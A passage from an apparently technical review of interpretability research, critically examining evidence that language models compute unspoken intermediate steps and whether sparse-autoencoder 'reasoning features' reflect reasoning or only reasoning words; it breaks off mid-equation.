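The probe results follow the form of the answer, but the accuracies are less clear-cut. The two mixed designs did almost equally well, and among the models with single-token answers, splitting the input raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%. Baeumel and colleagues' claim that performance depends mainly on the output rests more on the training runs, in which models that answered digit by digit learned faster and more reliably.

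The training loss explains why the output format matters so much for the probes. A model that must write 578 as one token has to choose among 1,000 numbers in a single step, so it needs the complete sum at "=" and gets no partial credit for a correct 5. A model that writes one digit at a time chooses among ten options at each of three steps and gets feedback on each digit, so it doesn't need the complete sum at "=".

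Baeumel and colleagues didn't extract function vectors, but one for addition at that position would probably represent a different operation in each model, though both could reasonably be labeled "addition". The digit-by-digit model needs only the last digits there, so 347 + 231 and 947 + 631 require the same step, adding 7 and 1. The single-token model has to do the whole addition.

Writing the leftmost digit first makes the steps depend on one another. In 347 + 271, the answer begins with 6 rather than 5 because the middle column, 4 + 7, carries a 1. The loss still scores one digit at a time, but the model can't reliably predict the first digit without taking the next column into account. The table gives the accuracy of the last layer's probes for models that write digits in each order. Guessing would give about 0.10.

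| Numbers in the question | Second digit written, last digit first | Second digit written, first digit first | Third digit written, last digit first | Third digit written, first digit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| split into digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| whole | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The models represented more of the later digits when they needed those digits to get the first one right. Probes also read much more from models that received whole numbers. So the output alone doesn't determine what a model works out in advance, even in this simple task.

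These are tiny models that only do addition. For large models, Baeumel and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that models with whole-number tokens develop three separate arithmetic pathways, one per digit, while models with single-digit tokens develop one. Those models use the same tokenizer for reading and writing, so the comparison can't show whether the input tokens or the output tokens are responsible.

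## How can an unspoken step be told from the answer it leads to?

Baeumel and colleagues could check for each digit of a sum because they knew what their small models had to compute. In a larger model, the steps between a question and its answer are harder to determine. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model presumably has to identify the spider first, but "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the commentary that Anthropic invited from several researchers, including Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda notes that frontier models can work through two or three steps of arithmetic before they write a token.

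In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the answer changed from "8" to "6". It's natural to conclude that the model looks up the legs of whichever animal it finds in its own state. But suppose that each animal's direction also contains a little of the answer:

$$v_{\text{spider}} = s + 0.3\,u_8, \qquad v_{\text{ant}} = a + 0.3\,u_6$$

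Replacing an amount $c$ of the spider direction with the ant direction then adds $0.3\,c\,(u_6 - u_8)$ to the state. If this term reaches the final layer unchanged, it raises the logit of "6" relative to "8" by $0.3\,c\,\|u_6 - u_8\|^2$. With a large enough $c$, the answer would change even if the model never looked up the number of legs. Such a mixture is quite plausible, since text about spiders often mentions eight legs.

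### Thinking about one thing while writing another

One way to avoid confusing an unspoken step with the answer is to have the model write something unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the "ook" in "crookedly", they applied the Jacobian lens, which shows the words a state tends to lead to now or later. "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared. In the last few layers, the lens showed "edly", the rest of the word. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens at the same position showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly".

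The next token is "edly" in both cases, so none of the other words can be preparation for it. "Nine" is the most interesting because it is in neither the prompt nor the output and comes before "seven", as an intermediate step should. "Seven" is more ambiguous because the lens also counts later tokens, so the word could mean that the model is ready to give the answer if asked.

The instruction to concentrate also matters less than it seems to. Mentioning the target in the prompt was enough to put it in the lens on most trials, and telling the model to think about it added only modestly to that. Gurnee and colleagues found somewhat better evidence that the model is doing arithmetic when they gave it two silent tasks at once and checked how often both showed up in the lens at the same token. Citrus fruits and farm animals shared tokens about as often as chance would predict (46% against 53%).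 Citrus fruits and a calculation's answer shared them much less often than chance would predict (9% against 29%). The answer reached the top five words in 72% of these trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task. A mere association with the digits in the prompt probably wouldn't displace the fruit like this. Still, nothing in the copied sentence depends on the answer, so the experiment can't show that a model uses such a value.

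### Swapping the step

To test use, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts in the hidden state. The lens directions for two words usually overlap, so they first work out how much of each the state contains. If $V$ is the matrix with columns $v_{\text{spider}}$ and $v_{\text{ant}}$, and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the two amounts are

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad \text{and the new state is} \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

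where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything in the state at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Some results are hard to explain by a hidden answer. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line on "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the plan changed the ending to "morning light". A direction that merely favored the word "light" should have changed only the last word, but the swap also changed "coming" to "morning".

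In another case, the prompt gave a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model was supposed to repeat the last choice if happy and switch if sad. The lens showed "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and swapping one for the other changed the model's choice in both directions. "Switch" has no obvious connection to the letter B, and switching led to B only because the previous choice was A.

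Gurnee and colleagues used 50 factual questions with one unspoken step, and replaced that step with another of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tried the same swap on several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" gave Beijing when the question was about the capital, Chinese when it was about the language, and Asia when it was about the continent. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded at the standard strength and 101 at double strength. At the standard strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may represent small numbers in a form that the lens directions for number words don't match. If so, a failed swap is weak evidence about whether the model uses the number.

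Numbers did work in one longer calculation, "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", which Sonnet 4.5 answers with 49. This example comes close to separating an operation from its result.

| What they swapped | Answer the swap implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
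| 7 for another number | depends on the number | more likely, but not the top answer |
| 4 or 17 for another number | depends on the number | almost none |

The same "63" leads to 133 when it replaces the first intermediate result and to 70 when it replaces the second. Later layers probably double the number and add 7 in the first case, and only add 7 in the second. If the "63" direction carried the answer instead, it would have to carry a different one each time.

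The "doubled" swap changes the operation and keeps the 21, but doubling already combines multiplication with one of its operands. The lens showed a word for multiplication but never the 2 separately, and the researchers suspect that the model merges them before it multiplies. In the first addition, the lens directions for 4 and 17 had almost no influence, so the model apparently computes 21 in a form that the lens misses. These results come from a single problem, which the researchers chose for its clear structure. Most of the influence on the answer in their graph of the computation came from unnamed parts.

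### What the timing rules out

Gurnee and colleagues ran a separate control to check whether the intermediate concept contained a hidden answer. They swapped either the concept or the answer, starting at different layers. If swapping "spider" worked only because "spider" contained some of the answer "8", the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the Sonnet 4.5 trials where swapping worked, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

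This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the spider direction contains the same "8" direction that the answer swap uses. But an early layer could still represent "eight legs" along a direction that the lens doesn't label "8", and the spider direction could overlap with that one. The control also gives a median over successful swaps, so some of those successes could still come from a hidden answer.

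Nanda describes a more specific alternative in the invited commentary. Suppose that countries and capitals are related by a fixed shift:

$$\text{Paris} \approx \text{France} + k, \qquad \text{Beijing} \approx \text{China} + k$$

A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne could then activate a general "Frenchness" and, separately, the shift $k$ for capitals. Adding them gives Paris, without the model first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Replacing France with China would still give Beijing. The test with several questions can't rule this out, because languages and continents could have their own shifts.

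Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer, whereas the two swaps should work about equally well if France and Paris shared a general Frenchness. But in Nanda's replication on Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed to replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda is still convinced by the main claim, that models store intermediate results for later layers to use. For factual questions, though, the evidence against a hidden answer comes mostly from Claude.

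Arithmetic gives a stricter test of timing because it also shows when a step stops mattering. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Opus 4.5's state over many calculations whose first sum was a number other than 21, subtracted the average over those whose first sum was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. They did the same for 42 and for the final answer, 49. This method doesn't use the lens.

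| Value replaced | Depth at which the replacement changes the answer |
|---|---|
| 21 | around 71% |
| 42 | around 79% |
| 49 | only the last few layers |

Replacing the vector for 21 had no effect in the last few layers, where replacing the one for 49 does, presumably because the model had already used the 21. If the vector for 21 worked by carrying the final answer, replacing it should still have had an effect there. An effect that starts in early layers also shows that a vector isn't just the finished answer, but an effect that ends before the last layers is better evidence.

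### Which part of the step matters?

A lens direction may capture only a small part of how the model represents "China". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They computed the difference of averages described in the first section, using prompts that asked different questions about the concept. Varying the questions was sensible because it also varied the answers, so averaging should remove much of any hidden answer from the vector.

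They then split each vector into a word-aligned part and a remainder. The word-aligned part was the closest match they could build from 25 lens directions, and it accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variation. They repeated the swaps on 90 questions with each part.

| Part swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| single lens directions | 60% |
| word-aligned part | 61% |
| remainder | 28% |
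| remainder, with the word-aligned part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row tests whether later layers use the remainder to rebuild the word-aligned part. Holding that part fixed at every layer prevents the rebuilding, and most of the remainder's effect disappears. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the word-aligned part carries the internal reasoning.

The last row is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because holding the word-aligned part at its original values also keeps an intact "China" in the state, which competes with the new concept. The 6% shows that the remainder can't easily override an intact word-aligned copy, but not that the remainder does nothing in normal use.

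In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness point out that the lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model too. They add that a model might have different representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, though the lens would show both as "dog".

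### Readable words without an effect

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the task. As the section on languages described, swapping Spanish for French changed which author the model named but not the language in which it continued the passage. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on eight passages with several kinds of question. After the swap, the model gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when they inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, the model still said yes. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all these tasks, so its presence didn't show which tasks depended on it.

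The swap was made only at the tokens of the question, which left the passage intact, so a model continuing the text can take the language directly from the passage. The experiment shows that continuation doesn't depend on the word-aligned "Spanish" at the question, but it may depend on a similar representation elsewhere.

In the opposite case, the model uses information that the lens doesn't show, as it does with line breaks. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at roughly the right place, so it must have kept some count of the characters, but no number appeared in the lens. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties, this time at every position, didn't move the line breaks.

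The count became visible when the question required it. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and after the researchers swapped numbers, it answered 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F" before the swap and "S", as in "sixty", after it. The first-letter question separates the step from the answer because the researchers swapped numbers and the output changed from one letter to another. Numbers also appeared at more positions for this question than when the model only had to state the count.

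In another experiment, the direction for a word helped the model avoid saying that word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a country or other concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers removed the direction for the implied concept either early (38–54% of the model's depth) or late (75–92%).

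| Direction removed | Task: name the implied concept | Task: name something else |
|---|---|---|
| early | almost no change | names the implied concept about five times as often by mistake |
| late | names it less often | names it even less often by mistake |

Removing the early "France" direction made the word more likely when the model had to avoid it. If the direction had meant "say France", removing it should have made the word less likely in both tasks. The late direction did behave as if it meant "say France". Removing a different concept's direction affected avoidance much less, so damage alone doesn't explain the result. A researcher who tested only the late layers would have called the "France" direction an output feature and missed its use in avoiding the word.

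### Removing the words altogether

Each swap targets one concept. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a band of layers, whatever concepts they represented. They kept any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. Removing directions over the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to almost zero.

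| Little affected | Reduced to well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice knowledge questions | two-step questions |
| judging sentiment or grammar | trivia questions |
| finding the odd one out | completing analogies |
| copying an answer out of a passage | decoding a cipher |
| | translation, summaries and sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues read this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks in the right column also require the model to produce words that nobody has given it, while those in the left column let it choose from a few options or copy from the prompt. The procedure spared the likely next token but not the words planned for later, so some of the damage could come from deleting the planned text. Trivia questions support this suspicion, since many need only one step of recall.

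The removal reduced performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This fits the researchers' view that a model has less need to hold intermediate results internally when it writes them down. It also fits the simpler view, because a number the model is about to write is among the likely next tokens, so it is not removed. *J-Space* adds that stronger or later removal can make the text incoherent, so the separation between kinds of task is substantial but not complete.

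### Ruling out copies of the question

A supposed step could also contain the question, not just the answer. If a hidden state still holds 3 and 5, a probe trained to find their sum may succeed by combining the two numbers itself.

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) measured how much of the question remains in a state. Merin took groups of ten word problems that differed in a single digit and subtracted each group's average state, which left mostly the effect of that digit. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could then read the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models and 92–97% of the time in a fourth, where guessing gives 10%. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right only 12–27% of the time. In the fourth model, a probe could even read the color of some benches in an irrelevant added sentence almost perfectly. A failed probe is therefore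 weak evidence that information is missing, and a successful probe for a sum may be reading leftover operands.

Shalev Merin therefore compares each probe with the best score that copies alone would allow. If the state is $f(a) + g(b)$, a linear probe can only add separate scores for $a$ and $b$. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 and the probe has to tell whether they differ, it can get at most three of the four combinations right. A score above such a limit means the model has combined the operands in some way.

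The model may still not have combined $a$ and $b$ in a useful way, because a generic mixture of the two can make both $a + b$ and $a - b$ readable, regardless of which one the problem needs. To test for this, Shalev Merin varied the operation in a problem where a friend either gives Maya stickers or takes some from her. Maya then uses some more, so the answer is either $a + b - c$ or $a - b - c$. Shalev Merin used Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times. After removing copies of the numbers and the answer's last digit from the model's states, Shalev Merin measured how much of the remaining variation $a + b$ and $a - b$ each explained.

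| Problem | $a + b$ | $a - b$ |
|---|---|---|
| "gave" | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| "took" | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The score is the average lead of the needed combination over the other one:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.006 - 0.004) + (0.008 - 0.001)\big] = 0.0045$$

A state that always favored sums would gain in the first bracket and lose the same amount in the second. Dividing by the average share of the needed combination, 0.007, gives a ratio of about 0.64 (0.63 using unrounded figures). The highest ratio in 420 simulated sets of states with only generic mixing was 0.19, and Shalev Merin had set the threshold at 0.30. So the state follows the operation, though the effect is less than 1% of the remaining variation.

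That still doesn't make $a + b$ a step. The model was in the middle of writing the answer at this point, and

$$(a + b - c) + c = a + b.$$

A state that combined the answer with a copy of $c$ would look the same. The test was inconclusive at an earlier point, before the model had read $c$, and replacing the entire state there didn't change the answer. Replacing the $a + b$ part while the model was answering changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random part. These results don't settle whether Ouro uses the sum.

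A test on Qwen2.5-7B gave a much stronger result. The prompt asked for the capital of the country where a given city is located. Replacing the part of the state that identifies the country with another country's, at the city's name, changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 cases. At the end of the prompt, the country could be read with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12, but replacing it had no effect. Replacing the whole state there also had no effect at any layer tested up to 20. The model therefore used the information about the country at the city's name but not at the end of the prompt, although it was present in both places.

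This is good evidence for where the model uses the information, but weaker evidence that the information is the country. Each country has one capital, so a vector that separates countries separates capitals equally well. The prompt mentions "capital" before the city, so the model could already have found the capital at the city's name. Using vectors from the prompts about capitals in prompts that ask for the currency would help show whether the vectors represent the country or the capital.

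### Pairs with the same answer

Shalev Merin's best design for this purpose uses two problems with the same answer but different intermediate steps. In the simplest version, the model has to find $b = d_1 + d_2$ and then $a = k + b$.

| | $k$ | $b$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Partner problem | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Original, with the partner's $b$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both problems have the answer 6, so a patch from the partner can't change the model's answer by carrying the partner's answer. If the patch carries $b$ separately from the answer, the model should answer 3, which is wrong for both problems.

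Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs faithfully and iteratively compute answers during CoT* that models compute such intermediate values only while they write out their reasoning. To test this, Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B answer directly and replaced the whole state, after every layer, at the five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer. For comparison, Shalev Merin applied the same patch at the token of the operand that differed.

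| Position replaced | Same answer: changes to the predicted one | Different answers: changes to the partner's |
|---|---|---|
| the operand's own token | 88–90% | over 99% |
| the five positions in between | 0.2–0.3% | about 8% |

So the model doesn't carry $b$ on its own past its equation. The last column is needed because pairs with the same answer can't detect a finished answer being carried to the output. The 8% there is above zero but below the threshold Shalev Merin had set in advance, and most of it came from the "=" just before the answer.

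An ordinary probe could read $b$ at the last token of the question with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. That result alone would have been misleading, because the model did not use the state there. The operands' tokens kept influencing the answer until about layer 23 of 28, so the model may compute the answer late and all at once, or look up the three numbers in something like a memorized table. In either case, there would be no separate unspoken step to find.

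Information copied from the question can also make an intervention's result misleading. When the model wrote a short chain of reasoning, replacing the directions for $b$ at the end of its equation changed the written $b$ in 30% of pairs. After Shalev Merin removed the overlap with the copied digit, the figure fell to 2%, so the directions labeled "$b$" had worked mostly through the copied operand.

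The test for the operation can show that a value follows the operation, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. In small transformers that Shalev Merin trained from scratch, the test gave a positive result wherever the intermediate value was present, including positions where the model never used it.

### When an intervention misleads

Even an intervention that changes the answer may not reveal what the model normally does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can work through a path that is normally inactive. For example, suppose a model's state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for spiders and −1 for ants, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every normal prompt, but a positive value would make the model favor "8" and a negative value would make it favor "6".

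$$h_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0), \qquad h_{\text{ant}} = (-1, 0), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

Now patch only the part along $v$ from the ant state into the spider state:

$$h' = h_{\text{spider}} + \big[(h_{\text{ant}} - h_{\text{spider}})\cdot v\big]\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, so the model favors "6". The direction $v$ distinguishes spiders from ants and changes the answer as expected, but on its own the model never uses either coordinate this way.

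Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, that some reasonable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. Their objection concerns how to classify such cases. Either way, researchers can check a result by replacing the whole state instead of part of it. Replacing the whole spider state with the whole ant state gives (−1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged. If part of a state has an effect that the whole state doesn't, the part is probably acting through an idle path. In the test with cities, replacing the whole state at the city's name changed the answer in 85% of cases, compared with 79% for the country part. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the whole state could work through other directions.

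The Jacobian lens gives some protection. In this example, only the second coordinate affects the output, so the lens direction for "8" would be (0, 1). The spider state contains none of that direction, so a swap that exchanges existing amounts would have nothing to exchange. This may partly explain why swaps in Claude mostly failed where the original concept was weak in the lens. The protection is incomplete because a lens direction could combine a path the model is using with an idle one, and a swap would then exaggerate the effect.

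A patch can also fail to change the answer even when the model normally uses what the researcher removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. A researcher who measured only the final answer would underestimate what the disabled layer does.

Repeating the intervention at many layers makes it harder for the model to compensate. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they held the word-aligned part fixed, and Shalev Merin did it when he patched all five positions after every layer. In Ouro, Shalev Merin also replaced the sum in the first three passes through the layers, in case an intact answer had been overriding a change made later. This version changed about 4% of the answers.

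A negative result also needs a comparison in which the same test succeeds. Removing copies of the question and the answer from a direction can remove most of the direction. In Shalev Merin's small transformers, where the correct result was known, this kind of test worked reliably only when at least 55% of the direction remained. Only 35–54% remained in the first experiment on direct answers in Qwen, so the near-zero effect of the intermediate value is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

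## When is a "reasoning feature" only a feature of reasoning words?

Interventions can show that a model uses some part of its hidden state, but a researcher still has to decide what that part stands for. This is especially difficult for reasoning, because models that reason at length use recognizable phrases, such as "Wait" before they correct a mistake and "Let me check" before they check a result. A feature that is active whenever a model changes its approach could stand for the change or just for the word "wait".

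Some features respond to words in the text, and others, output features, promote words to come. A model may also have features for something it uses in between, such as a sign that the last step was wrong. Only these in-between features would be part of the reasoning itself, and they are the hardest to identify because they need not match any word.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure how closely a feature matches the words on either side of it. They apply the logit lens to the feature's direction in a sparse autoencoder and keep the 20 highest tokens, called $L$ here. They also collect the tokens on which the feature is most active, one from each of 20 to 100 sentences. Call these $T$. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $L$:

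$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up very high. They then find the token in $L$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If it has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{feature turned up}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

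For a token ranked near the top, $r/V$ is close to zero, so the output score is roughly how much the feature raises the probability of one of its own words.

One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms of "hair". Turning it up to a moderate strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

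The "primary" example matters for reasoning too. Turning up a feature that only detects "wait" might make the model write whatever usually follows "wait", such as a correction. The feature would then seem to cause corrections even though it plays no part in the model's normal decision to make one.

In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between scored low on both, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they play intermediate roles. They may, but the scores are weak evidence for this because both depend on $L$, and the logit lens often works poorly in a model's middle layers. A feature for "the last step was wrong" would score low on both, as would a feature for a topic that has no token of its own.

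The output score predicts which features steer well. Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from $L$ appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with output scores above 0.9. This is partly circular, since the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, is a better test. The filtered features scored 0.546 on it at one layer and 0.470 at another, about three times the benchmark's original results for sparse autoencoders. But Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387 at those layers, so filtering improved the scores by 86% and 21%.

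### Features that survive a change of subject

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, sorts features by how they behave across prompts that share a sentence structure but differ in content. The method records the word on which each feature peaks. A feature counts as "say X" if it is mostly active on small words such as "is", just before the token it promotes.

In the main test on the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B, Birardi changed a prompt about Dallas, whose answer was Austin, to one about Oakland, whose answer was Sacramento. Of the 39 features studied, 25 (64%) behaved the same way after the swap, and their average layer was 6.3. The other 14 had an average layer of 16.4 and were mostly "say X" features, such as "say Austin".

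This fits the division between early input features and late output features, though Birardi's rule counts a feature as "say X" only from layer 7 on, so some of the result follows from the definition. A feature's survival also doesn't show that it does the lookup. Both prompts contain "capital" and "is", so a simple detector for "capital" would pass the test perfectly, and the surviving features include ones for those words.

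Birardi also found almost no correlation ($r = 0.02$) between how strongly a feature was active and how much it influenced the answer. Researchers usually look for reasoning features by their activity, and this result suggests that they may select features with little influence on the answer. The study covers a handful of prompts in a small model.

### How researchers find reasoning features

The usual way to find a reasoning feature is to compare a model's states on reasoning text with its states on other text and keep whatever differs most. Versions of this method use different criteria for what counts as reasoning.

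Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied reasoning behaviors in three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, its large reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to label passages in the models' reasoning as backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example and so on. To get a vector for each behavior, they averaged the hidden states over the start of the passages with that label and subtracted the average over all the text. On 50 new tasks, the models backtracked more when the backtracking vector was added and less when it was subtracted. They conclude that linear directions control these behaviors.

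This method can still pick up particular words, even though it uses no word list. The averages cover the opening tokens of each passage, where "wait" and "but" are common. Venhoff and colleagues also chose layers by how much the vector changed the next-token prediction, which favors vectors that promote particular words. They avoided early layers where the vectors resembled input tokens, but that guards only against input features.

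Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, began their search for reasoning features with words. They compared R1's solutions to a set of problems with standard written solutions, and selected ten words that R1 uses unusually often and that suggest reasoning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. They scored features higher for being active within a few tokens of these words, and lower for responding to only one or two of the ten. From the resulting 200 candidates, they selected 46 features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection, after inspecting examples and the tokens each feature promotes.

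Steering with some of these features improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the best feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems. On MATH-500, the best result was 95.4%, up from 93.2%, and one feature made the reasoning 20.5% longer. Galichin and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the features correspond to the model's reasoning. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nine of the ten features in the final test were chosen for having already done best on MATH-500, and the AIME gain of four problems is small.

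A feature for "wait" could plausibly produce gains like these by making the model write more, which gives it more chances to find a mistake. Of all the steering results, this explanation fits least well for the feature behind the largest gain on AIME, which made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks while accuracy rose on each, though that could be luck.

### Adding reasoning words to ordinary text

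Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features found by contrast respond to more than words. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on reasoning text and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
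- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they took 64-token passages from two collections of written reasoning, one on difficult mathematics problems and one on general questions, and compared them with passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web. For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated the difference between the averages in units of the standard deviation $s$:

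$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ for each combination of model, layer and collection. This gave 22 configurations, including some repeats that used other ranking methods.

Next, they found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and put a few of them into ordinary passages, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, including at the start, scattered through the text, and as two- or three-token phrases. They kept the largest effect, counting an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations as strong and one of at least 0.2 as weak. The table gives the range over layers and collections for each model.

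| Model | Features with a strong effect | Features with at least a weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| R1 imitation, 8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that a few inserted tokens activate 45–90% of candidate features. That range covers the first three models and includes weak effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a weak effect of 0.2 would mean that a passage with inserted tokens activated the feature more strongly than an unaltered one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A strong effect of 0.8 would raise that to about 71%. Inserted tokens strongly affect a large share of the supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 but very few in Gemma 2.

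Ma and colleagues also give the activations themselves for one layer of Gemma 3 12B. The mean over all candidate features was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so inserting a few tokens closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the median gap closed by only 36%. The mean depends heavily on a few features with very large activations, so the median is a better guide to the typical activation at that layer, for which the inserted words explain well under half of the difference.

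The comparison was with unaltered passages, so it doesn't show how much other out-of-place words would have raised the activations. Inserting equally common tokens unrelated to the feature would measure this.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

In the main experiments, 10–55% of the candidate features hardly responded to the inserted words. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for at most 20 of these features per configuration. They gave it each feature's top tokens and some passages where the feature was active. Gemini then generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects, ordinary text that fit the hypothesis and might activate the feature, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that might not. The researchers ran each text through the model under study. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it reached half of the feature's highest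 activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5%.

None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 117 features tested in the three additional models passed either.

The examples are fairly convincing. One feature was active on passages that planned how to answer a question, but also on directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass. Another was active on text about splitting a calculation into parts, and also on text about wrapping plates "separately" and cups "individually". A feature that was active on a first-person account of subtracting 4 stickers from 7 was inactive when Gemini described the same subtraction impersonally. These features seem to respond to a style of writing in which someone says "I need to" and "first" before doing something.

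But some of the supposedly ordinary text contains reasoning. A decision to wrap the plates separately so that they don't break is a plan, with a goal and a means. A feature that responds to both this and a plan for a calculation could represent planning in general. The impersonal paraphrases are better evidence, because a general planning feature should have stayed active on them, but some report a solution without working through it.

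It's also unclear which features would pass this test. A search with up to ten rounds of five attempts at each kind of text might find exceptions to almost any feature, including ones researchers trust. Running the same procedure on a feature for dogs or for French text would show whether reasoning features are unusual in failing.

### Why a sparsity penalty favors a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a hidden state $h$ from directions $v_i$, and training penalizes the size of the entries $z_i$ it uses:

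$$\text{minimize} \quad \Big\|h - \sum_i z_i v_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

If the directions are at right angles to each other, the best solution shrinks every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. It therefore removes many small entries but reduces one large entry only slightly.

Suppose that a state during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

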